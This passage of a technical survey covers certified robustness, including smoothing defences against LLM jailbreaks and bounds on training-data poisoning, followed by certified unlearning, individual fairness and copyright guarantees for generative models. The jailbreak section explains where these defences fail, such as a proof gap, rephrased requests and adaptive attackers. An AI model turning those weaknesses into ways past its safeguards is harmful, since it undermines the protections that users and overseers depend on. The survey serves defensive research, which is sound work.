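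A stable prediction can also be wrong. A classifier that labels every picture a cat has an unlimited certified radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that such a trivial classifier can score arbitrarily well on average certified radius, a popular measure of progress that averages the radius over a test set and counts misclassified images as zero. They also found that existing training methods improve this average while making the model less robust on hard images. Certified accuracy avoids this problem on a test set, where the correct labels are known. A user with a new photograph learns only that any alteration smaller than the certified radius did not change its label.

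### Certificates for language models

Randomized smoothing doesn't apply directly to text, because there is no way to add a little Gaussian noise to a word. Language-model defences instead change or hide random parts of the prompt to try to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to obtain answers that the model's training should prevent.

SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that a jailbreak fails whenever at least k characters of the attacker's text change. It therefore covers only jailbreaks this fragile, whereas the theorem for images covers every alteration within the radius. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the defence's loss in ordinary performance as "modest, yet non-negligible".

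Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with seven billion parameters. The success rate of jailbreaks fell gradually as more characters were changed, and did not drop to zero at any particular number of changes, k. They therefore assume only that a jailbreak rarely survives k or more changes. In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them from the attacker, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy. They set k to 6 and assume that a jailbreak survives six or more changes at most 5% of the time. A copy has at least six changes in the attacker's text about 98% of the time, so it defeats the jailbreak with a probability of at least 93%. By their formula, a vote among ten copies would fail about once in 50,000 attempts.

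This calculation is too optimistic if some jailbreaks survive random changes more often than others. The 5% comes from average success rates over many jailbreaks. If one jailbreak in twenty survived every change and the rest survived none, the average would be the same, but no number of copies would stop that one. The curve that Kumarappan and Mehrotra fit to their data levels off at 1.3%, which is consistent with a few such cases. They also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the random changes, and a future jailbreak may be less fragile than the ones they measured.

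Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, try to avoid assumptions about the attack. Their system keeps a random subset of the tokens in the user's message, hides the rest and classifies the result as something to refuse or answer. It repeats this many times and takes a vote. If the attacker changed r tokens, a sample misses all of them with some probability ρ, and the model then receives the same input as it would have without the attack. Each label's share of the vote can therefore change by at most 1 − ρ, so the attack can't change the outcome if the winning label leads by more than 2(1 − ρ).

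The paper's theorem requires only a lead of more than 1 − 2ρ, but its proof doesn't show that this weaker condition is enough. The difference matters for the recommended setting, which keeps 70% of the tokens. If an attacker changes a single token, 70% of the samples include it, and in the worst case all of those samples, a majority, vote for the answer the attacker wants. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to even one changed token, although the paper reports a certified average of about 14. The system may still be useful in practice, since in experiments it reduced the success rate of one kind of attack from 84.2% to 1.2%.

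A certificate of this type is correct only if the system keeps fewer than half the tokens. If the system keeps 10%, the certificate can cover up to six changed tokens in a long message. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge was 34.2% at that setting, compared with 68.3% when the system kept 90%. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents another approach, which tries to repair the disrupted prompts, and gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general.

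Counting changed tokens is also a poor measure of how much a text has changed. An attacker may rephrase a request by replacing every token while keeping its meaning. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning, so a model stable enough to give both versions the same answer would be wrong on at least one of them.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker may instead tamper with the examples used in training, for instance to make a model mistake a particular stop sign for another sign. Here the original form of differential privacy applies, with the training data as the dataset. Suppose that training on clean data produces a model with this fault with probability p, and that the attacker alters k records. By group privacy, with δ = 0, the probability of the fault is then at most

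e^(kε) · p

The bound covers any way of choosing and altering the k records, and any fault that someone can describe as an event. But it grows exponentially with k. For a fault with a probability of 0.1% on clean data, the limits are:

| ε | Limit with 1 altered record | Limit with 5 altered records | Records needed to make the bound empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.16% | 70 |
| 1 | 0.27% | 14.8% | 7 |
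| 2 | 0.74% | None | 4 |
| 8 | None | None | 1 |

At VaultGemma's ε of 2, the privacy guarantee gives no meaningful bound on the effect of altering four or more training sequences. It therefore doesn't rule out that four altered sequences could corrupt the model, but it doesn't show that they could.

A company could also train many models and use their majority vote. Suppose 90% of models trained on clean data would give the correct label. An attacker who alters k records can raise the share of wrong answers from 10% to at most 10% × e^(kε), which stays below half if kε is less than ln 5, or about 1.6. The vote therefore withstands 16 altered records at ε = 0.1, one at ε = 1, and none at ε = 2.

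For Gaussian noise, the rule understates how many altered records the vote can withstand. Suppose the training procedure is as private as a single Gaussian release in which one record shifts the result by 0.1 standard deviations. Its ε is about 0.34 at δ = 10⁻⁵, for which the general rule covers four altered records. But k records shift the result by at most 0.1k standard deviations, and by the calculation behind the certified radius, a 90% majority survives a shift of up to 1.28 standard deviations. The vote therefore withstands 12 altered records.

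Even so, such numbers are tiny compared with most training sets. If an attacker controls 1% of the 60,000 MNIST images, ε must be below 0.012 for the general rule to put any limit on the probability of a fault that has a 0.1% chance on clean data. The definition also counts records rather than attackers, so someone who can contribute under a hundred false names uses up the protection a hundred times as fast.

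## Deleting training data with a certificate

When someone withdraws their data, certified unlearning lets a company adjust its trained model instead of retraining it. The adjusted model must be nearly indistinguishable from one that never used that data.

Let A be the training algorithm, D the dataset and S the set of records to delete. A deletion algorithm U takes D, S and the trained model A(D), and outputs a new model. U is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every D and S, its output is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the output of a baseline algorithm that is given only the remaining data, D without S.

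Chuan Guo, Ayush Sekhari and Seth Neel, each with colleagues, proposed versions with different baselines. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, compare the first two, and Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, describe the third:

| Version | Baseline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 2020 | Train on the remaining data | Training must be random, unless deletion is almost always exact |
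| Sekhari and colleagues, 2021 | Train on the remaining data, then run the deletion algorithm with nothing to delete | Training can be deterministic |
| Neel and colleagues, 2021 | Train on the remaining data, then apply the same processing, such as added noise, as before any publication | The company can keep an unpublished, noise-free model for the next deletion |

Suppose training always finds the same exact solution for a given dataset. Under Guo's version, the deletion algorithm must then output the retrained model, except with probability δ, so it can't use noise to hide a small error. Sekhari's version allows such noise because its baseline includes the same noise. It also accepts, with ε = 0, a deletion algorithm that always outputs the same untrained model. Guo's version rejects that algorithm. Chourasia and Shah consider this rejection a flaw, since a fixed model contains no information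 about the deleted record.

Companies can also prepare for exact deletion so that it takes less computation. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu et al., 2025) describes SISA, which splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. With 20 parts, deleting one record means retraining only one model. But 100 deletions spread at random would mean retraining nearly all 20, and each model learns from only a twentieth of the data.

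### Why private training is enough, and what it costs

A company that trained its model with differential privacy doesn't need to change the model to delete one record, because the model is already (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from one trained without that record.

For k records, group privacy raises the total to kε when δ is zero. To delete 6,000 of the 60,000 MNIST images at a total ε of 1, the company would have to train with an ε of 1/6,000 per image. Koloskova and colleagues calculate that the standard deviation of the noise must grow at least in proportion to k. This noise lowers the model's accuracy from the start, even if nobody ever asks for a deletion.

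Unlearning can require less noise than differential privacy because the company knows which records to remove. Suppose a hospital publishes the average age of 1,000 patients, and 100 of them withdraw. A differentially private average would need enough noise to hide any 100 patients. With unlearning, the hospital can publish the exact average for the other 900, which satisfies the deletion certificate with ε = 0 and no noise. The certificate doesn't protect those 900. Retraining a large model without the deleted records takes a lot of computation, so deletion algorithms approximate the result and add noise to hide the remaining error.

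### A Newton step for convex models

Regularized convex models, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, have a single best solution, and deleting a record usually moves it only slightly. Guo and colleagues estimated the new solution with a Newton step, and Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, study the same idea over long series of deletions. The step replaces the old weights β by

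β − H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the training objective on the remaining data and H is the matrix of its second derivatives.

An average is the simplest example, since it minimizes half the sum of squared distances to the data. The average of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4. After deleting 10, the gradient at 4 is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 and the second derivative is 3, so the step goes to 4 − 6/3 = 2, the exact average of the remaining numbers. In logistic regression the second derivative changes along the way, which leaves a small error. The company hides it as follows:

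1. It takes a Newton step and measures the gradient at the new weights. The objective curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction, so if the gradient's length is at most μτ, the weights are within a distance τ of the retrained solution.
2. If the gradient is longer than that, it takes another step.
3. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2τ√(2 ln(1/δ))/ε to every weight and publishes the result.

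The baseline is the retrained solution with the same amount of noise added. The two versions have centres at most τ apart, so this is the Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity τ. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the standard deviation of the noise is about 10.5τ. The company doesn't have to compute the retrained solution, because it can tell from the gradient how close that solution is.

Shang and colleagues assume a smooth convex loss, a strongly convex penalty, independent records with normally distributed features, and fewer weights than records. Their guarantees cover typical datasets drawn this way, not every possible dataset, although the gradient test relies only on convexity.

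### Noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

In a neural network, a small gradient doesn't show that the weights are near those of a retrained model, because the objective has many low points. Earlier certificates for networks assumed a limit on how fast the gradient can change, and most required the company to know this limit, which is hard to calculate for a modern network. Koloskova and colleagues need no such assumption. One version of their method works like this:

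1. Shrink the original weights, if necessary, to a total length of at most C₀.
2. Compute a gradient on the remaining data, clip it to length C₁, take a step with learning rate γ and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight.
3. Repeat step 2 until there have been T steps.
4. Continue training on the remaining data without clipping or noise.

The proof compares this with a run that starts from a model retrained without the deleted data. The two starting models are at most 2C₀ apart, and each clipped step can push them at most 2γC₁ further apart. The noise therefore has to hide a total difference of at most 2(C₀ + γC₁T), and each of the T steps can hide an equal share. For ε below 3 ln(1/δ), it is enough to set

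σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + γC₁T)² / (ε²T)

Step 4 never uses the deleted data, so by post-processing invariance it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. A second version also shrinks the weights at every noisy step, so the influence of the starting model fades exponentially. A third, called model clipping, clips the whole model instead of the gradient at each step.

Koloskova and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 photographs from a network with 20,000 weights, at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The table gives the number of passes through the data needed to reach each accuracy:

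| Accuracy | Retraining | Noise added once, then fine-tuning | Gradient clipping | Model clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

They also deleted data from a small network on top of a larger one that others had trained on public images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, gradient clipping reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes, while retraining took 34. A model trained with differential privacy never exceeded 20%, even with a much weaker ε of 50 for the whole deletion.

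The savings over retraining are modest, possibly because the theorem covers any original training algorithm, so the noise must hide the difference between any two starting models, including a trained network and an untrained one. If the method almost always reaches 50% accuracy within 23 passes when it starts from the trained network, then at ε = 1 it must also do so at least 37% of the time when it starts from an untrained one. The original model's knowledge can therefore help only a little, and some of the saving may have another cause, such as a better starting point than the usual random weights. Koloskova and colleagues also warn that the method is harder to scale to very large models, because every weight needs noise.

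### A series of deletions

Certifying each model separately may not protect a record when the company keeps publishing new models. Suppose a company deletes Alice's record but secretly keeps her yes-or-no diagnosis. It attaches to every later model one bit that matches the diagnosis 52.5% of the time. If the baseline attaches a fair coin flip, each release satisfies Neel's version with an ε of about 0.05. Yet a majority vote over 1,000 releases gives the right diagnosis about 94% of the time.

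Chourasia and Shah prove that such a leak is possible for any ε above zero, and propose forbidding hidden states. Without hidden states, and if deletion requests are fixed in advance, later models depend on the deleted record only through the first model published after the deletion. By post-processing invariance, the deletion guarantee for that first model then extends to all later ones.

This rule makes accurate deletion harder, because each deletion has to start from a published model that already contains noise. Shang and colleagues calculate how many Newton steps each deletion needs to keep such errors from building up:

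| What the company keeps | Certificate for each model | Certificate for the whole series |
|---|---|---|
| An unpublished, noise-free model | 1 step | 2 steps |
| Only published models | 2 steps | 3 steps |

These numbers hold with high probability for large datasets, and Shang and colleagues prove they can't be lowered in general for this method. To certify a series of T models, the company also needs about √T times as much noise relative to τ, the same growth as in advanced composition.

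One experiment tested the strictest case on logistic regression with 1,200 records and 300 weights, deleting 300 records one at a time. At the last deletion, the noisy starting model was on average about 3,350τ from the retrained solution. The first Newton step reduced this distance to 139τ, and by the end, before new noise was added, it was about 0.03τ. In a separate test on data that slows gradient descent, two versions of gradient descent needed more than 100 times as much computation as the Newton method.

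### Requests that depend on the model

Even exact retraining can reveal a deleted record if people request deletion based on an earlier model's output. In an example from Chourasia and Shah, each record is a number and the "model" is their sum. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does.

| | First dataset | Second dataset |
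|---|---|---|
| Records | −2, −1, 2 | −2, 1, 2 |
| First sum | −1 | 1 |
| Records deleted | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |
| Sum after deletion | 2 | −2 |

The company recomputes the sum exactly, so ε is zero. But an attacker who knows how people react, and sees only the final sum, learns whether the deleted record was −1 or 1. Something similar could happen if a model revealed that one member of a small community was in the data and the other members then withdrew. As with Bob's household in the disease count, other people's records reveal one person's private information.

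Chourasia and Shah compare the model after deletion with a baseline that does not depend on the deleted record or any request it influenced, rather than with a retrained model. Suppose a deletion algorithm has parameter ε₁ when requests are fixed in advance, and training and deletion are differentially private with parameter ε₂ for the records that stay. If requests can depend on p published models, the deletion parameter is at most ε₁ + pε₂. These parameters are measured with Rényi divergence, an average measure of privacy loss. With ε₁ = 0.1, ε₂ = 1 and three published models, the bound is 3.1.

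They also prove that some privacy for the remaining records is necessary. This requirement removes part of the advantage over private training, although the company can choose a weaker guarantee for the records it keeps than for those it deletes. Shang and colleagues leave adaptive requests to future work. It is less clear whether a deletion law should cover this kind of leak, since a company that has retrained from scratch no longer uses the deleted record, and the remaining evidence of it comes from other people's decisions to withdraw their data.

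### Auditing a deletion algorithm

The audit in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, published in July 2026, adapts the idea of planting many records at once:

1. The auditor sets aside some of the data and divides it into batches.
2. In each run, the auditor picks half of these batches at random, trains a model on them and the rest of the data, and asks the algorithm to delete the chosen half.
3. The auditor guesses from the final model which batches the training had used.
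4. After several runs, the average number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on ε.

If δ is zero, each final distribution is within a factor of e^ε of the same baseline, so any two are within a factor of e^(2ε) of each other. There are 20 ways to choose three of six batches, so a random guess at the chosen three is right 5% of the time. For an algorithm with ε = 1, no auditor could be right more than 28% of the time.

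For the main tests, the auditor set aside 4,500 CIFAR-100 images, either at random or mostly from particular classes, so each run deleted 2,250 of them. Methods with no valid certificate did very badly:

| Method | Lower bound on ε, random images | Lower bound on ε, mostly particular classes |
|---|---|---|
| Newton-style step on a network, where its convexity assumption fails | 142.5 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning on the remaining data | 81.5 | 84 |
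| Training to increase the error on the deleted data, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 |

The first result shows what can happen when someone uses a certified method outside the setting its proof covers. The second matters because fine-tuning is a common shortcut.

For model clipping with a valid certificate, the audit's lower bound on ε was about zero. It was still about zero when the certified ε was 100,000, which is too large to give a meaningful guarantee, so the audit may be weak against this method. On two convex problems with a certified ε of 5, the best lower bounds were 0.29 and 1.45. The main calculation also assumes that δ is zero, so it does not directly test certificates with a positive δ.

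If a deletion method has no proof, passing an audit is weak evidence that it works. Increasing the error on the deleted data failed clearly on images, but gave a lower bound of only 0.17 on a model trained on Shakespeare's text. Xue and colleagues warn that a company could report only the tests its model passes. An audit of the algorithm also doesn't show that the company ran it for a particular request, so forged training logs are a concern.

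### Altered copies of deleted images

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) report in *The Unseen Threat* that a model that has unlearned an image may still recognize slightly altered copies of it when a model retrained without it does not. They call this residual knowledge. They measure it by altering each deleted image many times and dividing the share of copies that the unlearned model labels correctly by the retrained model's share. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the deleted images showed residual knowledge at an alteration size of about 0.03.

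A certificate covers the event "the model labels this altered image correctly", because that event depends on the model and the guarantee is invariant under post-processing. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this, but conclude that certificates do not readily extend to altered inputs. Their comparison uses particular pairs of models, and two models retrained independently on the same data would also disagree about some altered images, even though ε is zero for retraining. Their theorem about certified models concerns an event with probability 2δ/(1 − e^−ε), or about 3 in 100,000 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

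The experiments are more convincing as evidence against uncertified methods. After plain fine-tuning, the ratio stayed well above 1, close to the original model's. Hsu and colleagues propose training the model to stop recognizing the altered copies, which lowers the ratio. But if the ratio falls far below 1, the model differs from a retrained one in the opposite direction, and that difference could also reveal that the company deleted something.

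### Removing data and removing a capability

Researchers also use "unlearning" to mean making a model lose a behaviour or an area of knowledge, such as how to build a weapon. Two papers from 2026 agree that this is a different problem from deleting records, but disagree about which problem should keep the name.

Yoon, Jun and No argue in *Position* (not the paper on certified robustness) that "machine unlearning" should mean only the deletion of specified data, judged against a model retrained without that data. They would call the other goal suppression, editing or alignment, depending on the method. Their main concern is that a model passes many tests if it stops answering certain questions. A model that refuses every question would pass, but a retrained model might still answer some of them correctly, having learned the answers from other sources.

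Stopping a model from giving answers may also leave the effect of the data in place. In one of their examples, a company trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission. The model later refuses to answer the original problems but still solves new ones better than it did before that training. If a model retrained without the data would lack this added skill, real deletion has to remove the skill too.

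*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) would call the deletion of data "untraining". It defines training as fitting a model to particular examples and learning as generalizing beyond them, so it reserves "unlearning" for removing what the model has generalized. If a company untrains three photographs of circles, the model may still recognize circles because other photographs of them remain in its training data. To unlearn circles, the model should match one that never trained on any circle.

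A model trained with differential privacy needs no change to untrain one record, but it may need a very large change to remove a whole concept. Triantafillou and colleagues also cite experiments in which methods designed for data deletion failed badly when the company had found only some of the corrupted examples it wanted to remove.

Yoon and colleagues' terminology fits the older formal definitions, while Triantafillou and colleagues' fits the everyday meaning of learning. The missing baseline for the second goal matters more than the choice of name. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest retraining without every example of the behaviour, but acknowledge that listing them all may be impossible in practice. A few examples also don't determine where the behaviour ends. Yoon and colleagues ask whether removing bomb-making from a model should remove only step-by-step instructions or also the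 relevant chemistry.

Some capabilities have no natural set of examples. Triantafillou and colleagues mention edge detection, which a model may learn from almost any image, and exclude such cases from their definition. A model might also work out how to make an explosive from ordinary chemistry textbooks. Retraining without the textbooks would remove much harmless knowledge, but retraining with them might leave the dangerous capability in place. Until someone chooses between these baselines, an auditor has no reference model for testing a claim that the capability is gone.

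## Fairness and copyright definitions that imitate privacy

If a bank lends only to people with a credit score of at least 650, applicants scoring 649 and 650 get opposite answers although they are almost equally creditworthy. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed individual fairness, a definition that forbids this by requiring similar people to have similar chances of each outcome.

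### Similar people, similar chances

Let M be a randomized classifier, which gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over outcomes such as approval and refusal. A metric d(x, y) states how different two people are for the decision in question. M is individually fair if, for every two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is a distance between distributions. With only two outcomes, D can simply be the difference between the two people's chances of approval. If the metric puts the applicants with scores of 649 and 650 at a distance of 0.01, their chances may differ by at most one percentage point. The bank therefore has to replace its sharp cut-off with a probability that rises gradually with the score.

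Differential privacy is a special case of this condition, with datasets in place of people. Let D be the largest logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of any outcome, and let d(x, y) be ε times the number of records in which datasets x and y differ. The condition is then ε-differential privacy. Fairness, like differential privacy, is preserved under post-processing. Dwork and colleagues discuss an advertising network that sorted web users into 66 groups, which the bank Capital One used to decide which credit cards to show them. If the network assigns people to groups fairly and the bank bases its offers only on the group, the offers are fair too.

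Anyone can count the records that differ between two datasets, but measuring how similar two loan applicants are takes judgment. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose the similarity metric and publish it for debate. They admit that justifying the availability of such a metric is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. Credit scores already serve as a rough metric, but a low score may reflect unequal opportunities.

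A bad metric makes the definition worthless. If the metric puts every two people at a distance of 1, any lender counts as fair, however it decides. Even a plausible metric can allow discrimination. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority that makes up a tenth of the population and in which 90% of people have low credit scores, compared with 10% of everyone else. A lender that wants to avoid the minority can show an insulting advertisement to everyone with a low score. This treats similar people alike, but it drives away a much larger share of the minority than of everyone else.

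### Fair parts that make an unfair system

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, show that several individually fair decisions can add up to an unfair result. In one example, a college admits a strong student with probability 50% and a weak one with probability 1%. The metric allows a gap of 49 percentage points, so the college is fair. But what matters most to a student may be getting into at least one college:

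| Colleges with these odds | Strong student gets in somewhere | Weak student gets in somewhere | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 49 |
| 2 | 75% | 2% | 73 |
| 5 | 97% | 5% | 92 |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% | 37 |

With enough applications the gap falls below 49 points again, but few students apply to more than ten colleges. Dwork and Ilvento also prove that the problem can't arise if every student has at least a 50% chance at every college.

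Decisions about different things can also interfere with each other. Suppose a recruiter and a seller of household goods compete for one advertising space on a web page. Ann and Beth are equally qualified for the job, so the recruiter bids for each of them with probability 80%. The seller bids for Ann, who has just had a baby, with probability 60% and for Beth with probability 10%, which is fair under a metric for interest in household goods. The seller pays more and wins whenever both bid. Ann then sees the job advertisement 32% of the time (40% × 80%) and Beth sees it 72% of the time, although the metric for jobs requires equal probabilities for them. Dwork and Ilvento prove that no rule for choosing between competing bids avoids this problem for all fair advertisers.

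Averages over large groups can hide the harm. If the recruiter notices that too few women see the advertisement and bids more for all women, it may reach more women like Beth while the seller still outbids it for new mothers. The average for women could then look right.

The website could remedy this by picking an advertiser at random, with the same odds for every visitor, and letting only that advertiser decide whether to show anything. If it picks each advertiser half the time, Ann and Beth each see the job advertisement 40% of the time. But Beth would see no advertisement 55% of the time, up from 18%, which costs the website money.

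The arithmetic of composition still holds in these examples. The gaps for separate decisions add up, so two colleges can produce a gap of at most 98 points, and the actual gap is 73. Pufferfish composes much worse, because two mechanisms that each leak nothing can together reveal everything. But the metric for college admission still allows a gap of only 49 points, whereas a curator can allow a larger total ε for more releases. Dwork and Ilvento add that each task has its own metric, so a gap that is harmless for one task may be disastrous for another. An auditor therefore has to examine the whole system, because tests of its parts can't establish that it is fair.

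### Staying close to a model that never saw the work

Generative models sometimes reproduce copyrighted text or images from their training data. To win a copyright case in the United States, the owner must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) bases a definition called near access-freeness on these two requirements.

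For each protected work C, the designer names a "safe" model, safe_C, that had no access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every work C, prompt x and output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that p responds to x with y, and k is a number of bits. Adding up the inequality over all outputs that are substantially similar to C gives a bound on copying:

Pr[p copies C] ≤ 2^k · Pr[safe_C copies C]

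If the safe model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of reproducing a poem by accident, a model with k = 10 has at most about a one-in-a-billion chance.

The condition applies to a model's outputs, whereas differential privacy applies to the algorithm that trained it, so a model could store its whole training set in its weights and still satisfy the condition. Vyas and colleagues consider this acceptable because copyright protects a particular expression, which takes many bits to copy, while a single bit can reveal a medical diagnosis.

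Because only the outputs matter, a company can meet the definition without adding noise:

1. It splits the training data into two halves so that no protected work appears in both.
2. It trains a separate model on each half, q₁ and q₂.
3. For each prompt, it gives every possible output the smaller of its two probabilities, then rescales these numbers to add up to 1.

Suppose q₁ has memorized poem A and q₂ has memorized poem B:

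| Output | q₁ | q₂ | Smaller value | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Poem B | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| New poem 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| New poem 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

The combined model never copies, even though each of the two original models does so half the time. It takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each output and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here the smaller probabilities add up to Z = 0.5, so rescaling doubles them. No output can be more than 1/Z times as likely under the combined model as under either original model, including the one that never saw the work, so k = log₂(1/Z), which is 1 bit here.

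Calculating the smaller probability for every possible text is impractical. Vyas and colleagues therefore also describe a version that draws outputs from an ordinary model and rejects any that are more than 2^k times as likely under that model as under at least one of the safe models. If half the outputs pass, the guarantee weakens by one bit.

The approach is still in use. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) keeps a strong model close to a safe one trained only on permissively licensed text, by limiting their total divergence over each response to a fixed number of bits.

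### How such a model can still copy

Aloni Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that near access-freeness does not prevent verbatim copying. Copyright does not protect the ideas in a work, so anyone may describe them in a prompt. Suppose the training algorithm secretly builds a table that lists each work under a description of its ideas. A user asks for advice in rhyme about getting through life, which matches the entry for Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

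The model trained on the half with the book returns it with probability 1. The other model was not trained on the book and gives it a probability of, say, 10⁻³⁰⁰. Every other text has probability zero under the first model, so the book is the only output for which the smaller of the two probabilities is above zero. Rescaling then raises that probability from 10⁻³⁰⁰ to 1.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because k depends on the prompt. Here k is about 997 bits, so the bound on the probability of copying is 100%. A company could refuse to answer when k is too large, but Cohen shows that even a small, fixed k is not enough to prevent copying if the user can send many prompts.

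Suppose k = 0.1 and the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip. The real model answers prompt number j with the j-th bit of its training data 53.6% of the time and with the opposite bit otherwise. The ratio 53.6/50 is about 2^0.1, so the model is 0.1-near access-free. But if a user repeats a prompt 5,000 times and takes the majority answer, the chance of getting that bit wrong is less than one in a million. The user can recover the whole dataset by doing this for every bit.

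Cohen describes this as a failure to compose. More precisely, the bound weakens to 2^(mk) after m prompts, because the factors for each prompt multiply as in basic composition, and the definition doesn't limit m. But if a model is trained with differential privacy, answering prompts is post-processing, so one ε covers any number of them.

Both proofs use training algorithms designed to leak, so they don't show that ordinary models behave this way. Cohen also discusses experiments by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator with this kind of protection. When they prompted it with a training image's original caption, it copied the image 0.40% of the time. Repeating the prompt and keeping the closest result raised this to 13.64%, and optimized prompts raised it to 77.36%. However, they fixed the share of outputs to accept instead of fixing k, so the original guarantee doesn't directly apply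 to what they tested.

### The clean room

Cohen's replacement takes its name from a practice in reverse engineering. A company gives a team the specifications of a rival's product but not the product itself, so that any resemblance must be a coincidence. The definition compares everything a user does with the real model to what the same user would do in such a room:

1. For a copyrighted work c, remove c and everything derived from it from the training data, and train a model on the rest.
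2. A user is β-blameless if, for every c, their final product would copy c with probability at most β when they work with that model. The same limit covers copyrighted works that have no trace in the training data.
3. A training algorithm is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user of the real model copies any copyrighted work with probability at most κ.

The user may send any number of prompts and edit the results. The hidden table fails this test because a user who only describes ideas would rarely reproduce a book in the clean room but does so every time with the real model.

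Differential privacy satisfies the definition if the dataset is "golden", which means that at most one item in it derives from any copyrighted work. Removing the traces of c then removes at most one item, so the real dataset and the clean one are neighbouring. By post-processing invariance, the user's final product is at most e^ε times as likely to copy c as in the clean room, plus δ. Adding up the risks for all N copyrighted works with traces in the data gives

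κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ

For ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, the risk κ is about 30 million times β. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10% risk, which requires a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A novelist who wants a risk of one in a billion needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. Cohen gives looser figures of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, which do not follow from the formula. Cohen also guesses that a careful person could achieve a β between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, so the guarantee may be just enough for the toast but not the novel. A positive δ increases the risk, and even VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ would add 0.002 percentage points, thousands of times the novelist's limit.

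The sum over all N works is pessimistic, as Cohen notes, because a realistic picture of a bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat. Golden data is a harder problem. A novel of 100,000 words would fill about a hundred of VaultGemma's training sequences, and the model's guarantee covers one sequence at a time. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible, which might be enough for fine-tuning, but calls one large enough to train a foundation model "hopeless".

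Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen therefore suggests a simpler rule for deciding who pays for copying: the model's provider pays if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts could examine the data and testify in court about how often the work appears.

### Influence that copyright allows

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2024) argues that limits on influence are both too strict and too lenient for copyright. Such limits are too strict because the law lets authors borrow ideas, facts and methods, and sometimes protected expression. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, for example, the US Supreme Court sided with the rap group 2 Live Crew, which had copied much of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" for a parody.

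The combined model of Vyas and colleagues would suppress such a parody along with exact copies. A model trained on the half with Orbison's song might produce the parody 1% of the time, while the other model almost never would. The combined model uses the smaller probability. The designer could let the safe model for the song learn from it in lawful ways, but Elkin-Koren and colleagues point out that the safe models for all other works would then have to learn from the song too, because the real model must stay close to every safe model. The designer would also need a way to separate lawful from unlawful influence when building those models, which is the problem the definition was supposed to solve.

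The limits are too lenient because protected expression can reach a model through other works. Andy Warhol made 16 portraits of the singer Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits could infringe Goldsmith's copyright even if the photograph was not in its training data. A safe model trained on everything except the photograph would still have learned from the portraits.

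Cohen agrees with these points but calls the idea that copyright reduces to privacy a "straw man", since neither proposal claims to capture the whole of copyright law. In Cohen's view, a sufficient condition for avoiding infringement may be too strict but must not be too lenient. The clean-room definition handles Warhol's portraits by removing every work derived from the photograph, but someone with legal knowledge has to identify those works. The definition does not help with parody, because private training limits lawful and unlawful influence equally.

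Cohen also accepts a legal objection to near access-freeness from Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann. A defendant who copied a work cannot escape liability by showing they would otherwise have copied it from elsewhere. The definition can therefore help only by making copies rare, and offers no defence once a copy has appeared. Elkin-Koren and colleagues would rather use such measures to help courts judge how original a work is, for example by checking how common its elements are in earlier works, and let the courts decide whether it was infringed.

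## Security games, world models and behavioural testing

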